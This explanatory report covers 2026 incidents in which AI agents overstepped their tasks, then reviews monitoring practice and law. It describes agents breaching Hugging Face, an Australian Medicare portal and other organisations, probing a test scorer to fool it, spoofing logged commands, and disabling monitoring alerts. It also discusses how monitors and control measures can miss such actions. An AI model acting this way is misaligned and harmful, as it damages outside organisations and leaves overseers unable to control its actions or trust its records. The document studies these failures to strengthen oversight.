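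The alarm and the diagnosis had both worked, but nobody decided to stop in response. On 5 July, after heavy use by agents had made the server unavailable, OpenAI discovered that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline and blocked the routes they had used, which repaired the flaw but didn't change what the agents were trying to do. Testing resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents were back on the internet through a different flaw. The leaders of incident response still didn't know how significant the messages between agents were.

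The attack moved faster than most organisations could respond. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, a Hugging Face server returned its internal settings to an agent, and 26 minutes later working credentials were on the message board. Once agents could run commands on one machine there, they took less than 13 hours to gain control across several groups of machines. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

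Hugging Face, the victim, detected the attack through its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits software that uses a language model to pick out real threats from routine security alerts. According to Dubach's account of the attack, access was cut off on Monday 13 July. This may not be the only reason the harm ended, because many of the agents' runs had already stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine.

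When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data, it did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, a monitor flagged a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of an underlying server. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, which connected the two investigations.

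Stopping every copy of the model took longer still. OpenAI reported that its workloads were shut down by 23 July, and it ended training and use of the model on 25 July. But on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

### What logs and written reasoning added

Records of actions helped people respond while the incident was still urgent. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. But the logs didn't identify the attacker, and Hugging Face still did not know which model had powered the attacker's agents when it published its disclosure on 16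 July.

They also did not establish the agents' motives. In late July, after Hugging Face published a more detailed account, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have considered their work cheating. METR's investigators had access to about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought, which contradicted that charitable reading. The transcripts showed agents looking for ways to trick the test's scorer, and joining the attack although they recognised that it was outside their assigned task.

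Even with this evidence, the two main accounts differ. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to the test, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Many agents had impossible tasks and had already found a way to produce the required answers, but they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

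The investigators also had to consider whether the agents had altered the evidence. METR found successful spoofing in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. In these cases, an agent ran a different command from the one shown, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate these records, but none affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. An operator can reduce this problem by recording actions where the agent cannot reach the record.

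This explanation took a long time to produce. METR's team, which included a researcher from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. Its report came out 44 days after Hugging Face cut off access. According to The Decoder, METR believes a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

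The delay mattered less for the longer-term repair. When OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from training, it found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software, found a way to copy the hidden original and was rewarded for it. Cheating and unauthorised probing of the surrounding systems both increased during training runs that contributed to the research model. When training rewards a fault, the rate of harm r can rise during the delay, and the simple formula then underestimates the harm caused by noticing late.

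### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and nobody had noticed. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, puts the break-in at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June (18 June in UTC).

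The agent read aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The government's systems missed the intrusion too. The prime minister said an investigation would look into why (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

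An audit eventually found it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched the records of billions of training and evaluation runs.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the break-in | 18 June to 11 August | 54 |
| OpenAI tells the agency | 11 August to 10 September | 30 |
| The agency confirms the flaw | 10 to 15 September | 5 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports a combined delay of 84 days for the first two stages. OpenAI sent its warning to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, first saw it during a daily check almost 36 hours later.

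The email described how the model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password, so the agency knew where to look. A clearer explanation could have shortened only the last five days. The intrusion was long over, and OpenAI had found no sign of continuing access. Officials could still close the flaw so that nobody else could use it, and the responsible minister asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected site.

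### Anthropic's tests

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests, with the earliest breach in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured tests and reports that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Stopping the agent that published such a package does not remove the package from systems that have already run it.

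The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. Anthropic's head of safeguards later told Australian parliamentarians that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases involving Australian websites, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). That search probably uncovered the three breaches. If so, another company's failure prompted the audit that found them. OpenAI has also described tests by outside organisations in which a configuration mistake gave its models internet access.

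### What developers changed

OpenAI previously monitored written reasoning mainly in employees' use of coding agents. It now aims to monitor every task in which a model has access to tools, including training and testing. It also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The default was the opposite on 27 June, when a run continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it.

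The company also reduced internet access from its research systems, removed Artifactory from the environment where the agents had worked, and began building tools to halt tests across the company. After the attack on its servers spread over a weekend, Hugging Face improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

An hour is still a long time for agents this fast. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions from 9 to 13 July, an average of about 160 an hour, and the first working credentials had leaked within 26 minutes. The new process would therefore have to catch agents while they were still preparing. OpenAI says that it would have done so, and that the current monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

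That claim comes from looking back at an attack whose pattern OpenAI already knew, and OpenAI says hindsight has improved its ability to find such behaviour. Its other published results have the same limitation:

- **Review before action.** In Codex, a second model can review actions that need special permission before they run. In preliminary tests on records of the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.
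- **Production instructions.** When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in Codex, models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. This measures the models' behaviour, not what a monitor catches.

"Most" doesn't specify how many actions the reviewer would have missed, and a persistent agent can try again. If a reviewer has a 90% chance of blocking each dangerous action, independent of the others, it has only a 35% chance of blocking all of ten attempts (0.9¹⁰). OpenAI has not given a miss rate on new kinds of attack or a false alarm rate alongside these figures. Results from earlier models may also be too optimistic for GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

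A response-time target starts to count only after a monitor has noticed something, so it is not a guarantee. An operator can get a guarantee by limiting both how fast an agent can act and how long it can run. If software allows an agent ten payments an hour of at most £100 each, and ends its session after two hours unless a person renews it, the agent can spend no more than £2,000 in that session even if every monitor fails. This holds only if the agent can't get around the limits or start further sessions. OpenAI's agents broke an assumption of this kind when they turned the server that supplied their software into a route to the internet.

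### Faults that people caught early

Some responses have been much faster. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that an alarm now sounds if a model under test uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said this had allowed the company to warn the government of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours, Infobae reports. The Medicare break-in took 84 days to report. The 48-hour figure measures only how soon OpenAI gave the warning, and the agent had already gained access by then.

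User feedback worked quickly on the flattering GPT-4o update because many people used the model and the change in its tone was easy to see. By contrast, few users could have noticed an agent reading files on a government server.

A monitor can also interrupt a task before the damage grows. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI redeployed a model designed for long tasks, adding a monitor that can pause a session. The user can then inspect what the model did and decide whether it should continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had previously misbehaved, the new controls caught far more of the unwanted actions.

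### Failures missing from the record

The dates above come only from failures that someone noticed and made public. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

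The wiki's moderators had begun deleting the pages in June, and one agent responded by posting a workaround for the others. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or systems linked to OpenAI. The researchers took this as evidence that employees had found out and shut the agents down. If so, OpenAI's staff corrected the fault months before the public could learn about it. In a letter to OpenAI, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) called the agents' efforts to evade safeguards more extensive than the company had previously disclosed.

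Missing cases can make detection look faster than it is. Suppose people notice half of all failures within a week and the other half only after a year. Three months after a group of failures began, the record would contain only those noticed within a week. The Medicare break-in might still be missing if the attack on Hugging Face had not led OpenAI to search its old records. Missing cases can also make detection look slower than it is, because a fault that a monitor stops within minutes may do too little harm for anyone to report it.

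## What do laws and industry commitments require?

Laws affect whether the public learns of a failure by setting what companies must monitor and report. They also determine when a person can demand an explanation. Some rules require a result, such as an error rate below 1% for an AI loan adviser. Others require only a procedure, such as checking a sample of its advice every month, and a company can follow that procedure exactly and still run a model that fails.

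### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so the duties apply to a bank's loan adviser but generally not to a chatbot that answers questions about transfers. Most fall on the provider, which puts a system on the market, and some on the deployer, which uses it. A bank that turns a general-purpose model into a loan adviser takes on the provider's duties as well.

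| Article | Duty | For whom | Result or procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | make the system transparent enough to interpret, and supply instructions that state its accuracy and limits | deployers | both, but the Act sets no measure of "enough" |
| 14 | design the system so that people can effectively oversee, override and stop it | the people assigned to oversee it | result, without a number |
| 15(4) | eliminate or reduce biased feedback loops "as far as possible" in systems that keep learning | anyone the outputs affect | best effort |
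| 72 | collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | the provider itself, and regulators who check its compliance | procedure |
| 86 | explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | the person affected | result: a "clear and meaningful" explanation |

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems such as the loan adviser. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 86 are in a later chapter than the other three, but they also cover only high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect before those dates.

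A provider can meet most of Article 13 of the EU AI Act now, because it requires an honest description of the system rather than an explanation of every output. The instructions must cover the system's technical means of explaining its outputs only "where applicable". Useful instructions for a language model would give its error rate with a statistical bound, along with the temperature and other settings used in the test, because changing those settings can invalidate the bound.

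Article 14 comes closest to requiring that human control works. Override and stop buttons are easy to build, although an agent may finish its task before anyone presses them. The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output. Awareness may not be enough, since participants in the coding experiment left most of the hidden defects in place despite a warning. A bank could measure what share of planted errors its loan officers catch, but the Act sets no minimum.

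Article 15(4) covers feedback loops in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose a loan-advising model wrongly treats one district as risky, and the bank retrains it on repayment records. Refused applicants have no repayment records, so the model never learns that many of them would have repaid. The bank could weaken this loop by approving a small random share of the applications that the model would refuse, but it could not prove that no other loop remains. The Article leaves unclear whether a model with fixed weights and a growing memory store counts as one that continues to learn.

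Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to collect data on its system and use them to check whether the system still complies with the Act. For this check, the provider can bound the error rate by reviewing a random sample of outputs, but the Article itself sets no maximum error rate.

### What a refused applicant can demand

Article 86 of the EU AI Act will give a refused applicant the right to an explanation from the bank even if a loan officer made the final decision. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but it mainly covers decisions made without real human involvement. In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The GDPR right may therefore also apply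 when a bank's officers sign each decision but approve nearly everything the model recommends.

The EU Court of Justice explained what the GDPR right to an explanation includes in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right.

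The word "actually" excludes explanations that are plausible but not faithful, which matters for language models. A bank that simply passed on a model's own account of its reasons could not be sure of complying. The court also suggested telling people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This form of explanation suits language models better, and the bank can produce it by editing the application and running the model several times.

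Suppose the model refuses an application in 19 of 20 runs when debts are 46% of income, in 2 of 20 when they are 39%, and in 18 of 20 when debts stay at 46% but the postcode changes. The bank then has good evidence that the debts mattered and that this change of postcode made no large difference. But twenty runs could easily miss an effect of ten percentage points, and another postcode might give a different result. With tests like this, current methods can probably meet the ruling for a structured loan application. Meeting it is harder for a decision based on a long conversation, because there are far more possible changes to test.

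### Explaining a decision without explaining the model

Both the GDPR ruling and Article 86 mostly require an explanation of how the bank reached its decision. Neither requires an account of how the model's activations produced the word "refuse". The law firm Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) separates five kinds of explanation, which would look like this for the loan:

| Kind | What the bank would explain | Possible with a language model? |
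|---|---|---|
| Process | what the model did, what the officer did, and in what order | yes, from records |
| Design | the model's purpose, features and training in outline | yes, if the developer supplies the information |
| Data | what the model learned from and what it received | the application, yes; the influence of training examples, only roughly |
| Rationale | the main factors behind the refusal | partly, by testing changes to the application |
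| Model | the full mechanism that produced the advice | no |

Debevoise argues that for most decisions a language model can meet the standard of explanation that people accept from each other. US credit law, for example, entitles a refused borrower to the specific reasons for the refusal, but not to every factor and its weight. A loan officer could not supply those weights either, and may not know whether their general view of the economy affected the decision. A law firm can say that a candidate impressed its interviewers without being able to say how much each grade or gesture counted.

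Nobody demands a complete account of the mechanism behind a person's decision, so it would be unreasonable to demand one from a model. But the argument leaves unclear how anyone would obtain the model's main reasons. Debevoise imagines a tool that scores résumés and can name the two factors that weighed most, yet also holds that a language model's account of its own reasons is almost certainly inaccurate. That is probably too pessimistic, since self-explanations do help observers predict models' behaviour, but an employer would still need separate tests to know whether those two factors did weigh most.

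An explanation of the process can also be true and still mislead. The bank could correctly write in its letter that a model assessed the application, that an officer reviewed the model's advice, and that the applicant's debts exceeded the limit. But if the model had advised refusal because of the postcode, and the officer had looked afterwards for a reason to justify it, the letter would hide why the application was refused.

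### Who can be held responsible?

Critics can also reply that people accept incomplete explanations from a loan officer because they have other ways to hold the officer to account. A manager or a court can question the officer, compare the answers with emails and past decisions, and punish a lie. Questioning a model further produces more text, and the model has no job, money or liberty to lose. People also give false reasons, so the main difference is what investigators can do after the first answer.

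Criminal law depends on this kind of inquiry. According to Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt?*, it generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, and traditionally holds a technology's operator responsible. But an operator may not have intended or expected what an agent did. One of the year's incidents listed in *Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026) is a false tip that Anthropic's agents sent to a real police department. Police could have asked a human sender whether they knew the tip was false. Because agents sent it, investigators would need the agents' records to learn what led to it, and the company's records to learn whether staff should have foreseen it.

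Winter argues that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that progress in capabilities must not reduce scrutiny. The Hugging Face investigation supports this, since investigators needed the agents' written reasoning to show that the agents had identified the attack as outside their task. If models' reasoning becomes less informative, future investigators will have less evidence.

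For the bank, this reply strengthens the case for having an officer who can reverse the model's advice and has to answer for the result, but it doesn't show that the bank must explain the model's computation. Investigators still need evidence, and the law may not require anyone to keep it. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that US state laws make developers report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. The EU Act does require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and companies must keep those logs for at least six months.

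### California's suit against OpenAI

The EU articles would have done little about the attack on Hugging Face, because they cover high-risk systems in use and the Act exempts most research and testing before release. California is relying on older, more general laws. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his claims that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests, and that this failure created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law.

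Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also counts it as one of 80 known incidents. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, and points to its published reports and stronger safeguards. The suit was still at the complaint stage, and the state had yet to prove its claims.

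The nuisance claim is closer to a duty of result than most of the EU articles are, because it depends on whether OpenAI endangered the public, not on whether it completed a list of steps. A court order could then require specific procedures, such as requiring staff to stop a test when a monitor raises a serious alert. That requirement would address the decision to let the run continue on 27 June.

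Part of the complaint is based on OpenAI's own disclosures. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites OpenAI's report that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that expects its reports to become evidence against it has a reason to publish less. Mandatory reporting would reduce this problem, because a company could not avoid the risk by staying silent.

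### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Some commitments go further than the law but have no legal force. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked these agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US president and technology companies. thezvi quotes many of the terms.

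| Assessor | What it examines | Time and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what existing monitors missed | METR sets priorities within that run; a broader test of monitors awaits agreement |
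| Transluce | the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | models' internal workings during training, for monitoring and debugging | mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |

The assessors can see material that outsiders normally cannot, including unreleased models and training data. Apollo will test, among other claims, that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion. This test directly addresses the decline in monitorability. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how such cuts affect its conclusions.

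Critics say the assessors have far less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports her comments and quotes Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, who calls Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to give assessors deeper access, and that they can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list.

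The missing access matters because faults in an organisation may not appear in its models or training data. An assessor studying the 27 June alert would want to know why staff let the run continue, and the best evidence would probably be their messages and recollections. thezvi observes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which could still make the models safer but would give the public less independent assurance.

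### Limits on development until monitoring improves

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers agree to stop at a shared limit until they can better understand and monitor their models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests basing the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.76, for example, typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 47% (e⁻⁰·⁷⁶), compared with 37% for GPT-3.5, whose log-perplexity is 0.99.

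According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI scored its models on company code kept out of their training, where lower scores are better, and the models began to solve long-standing mathematics problems consistently at around 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between about 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability is roughly 50%, and current ways of checking models to decline further. Pachocki's example of a milestone that would allow developers to continue is a successor to monitors that read the chain of thought, as quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

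Developers can track perplexity before anyone knows what a new model can do, but it is harder to compare across companies. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 20%. If one treats the word as a single token, its score for that token is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If the other splits the word into two tokens, its average score per token is about 0.80, although it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, so a simple comparison would make them look closer to the limit than they are. Dividing the total score by the length of the text in bytes would correct for this. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's test set and the same division into tokens, and reported 0.819 for its own model.

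A limit on perplexity would also miss whatever a model gains after pre-training. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have similar scores, so most of OpenAI's progress between them must have come from later training and from reasoning at length. Mint's *Explained* lists this among the weaknesses Pachocki acknowledges. A commenter on Davidmanheim's post says a developer could easily make the score worse without losing abilities it cares about, but Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to game. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

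Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, but developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The criteria for the first threshold should focus on monitorability, it says. Altman calls this "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

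Whether Pachocki's proposal demands a result depends on details he did not give. Business Standard reports that he named no initial limit or starting date, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. A milestone such as "develop a better monitor" would be little more than a procedure, while "show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of serious violations" would be a result. A monitor could meet the second milestone by catching all of about 300 independent planted violations, provided that real violations resembled the planted ones.

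Nothing yet requires OpenAI's rivals to accept a limit. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that on the day of OpenAI's second proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced systems. President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development, but Business Standard expects renewed efforts to pass safety rules after the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections.
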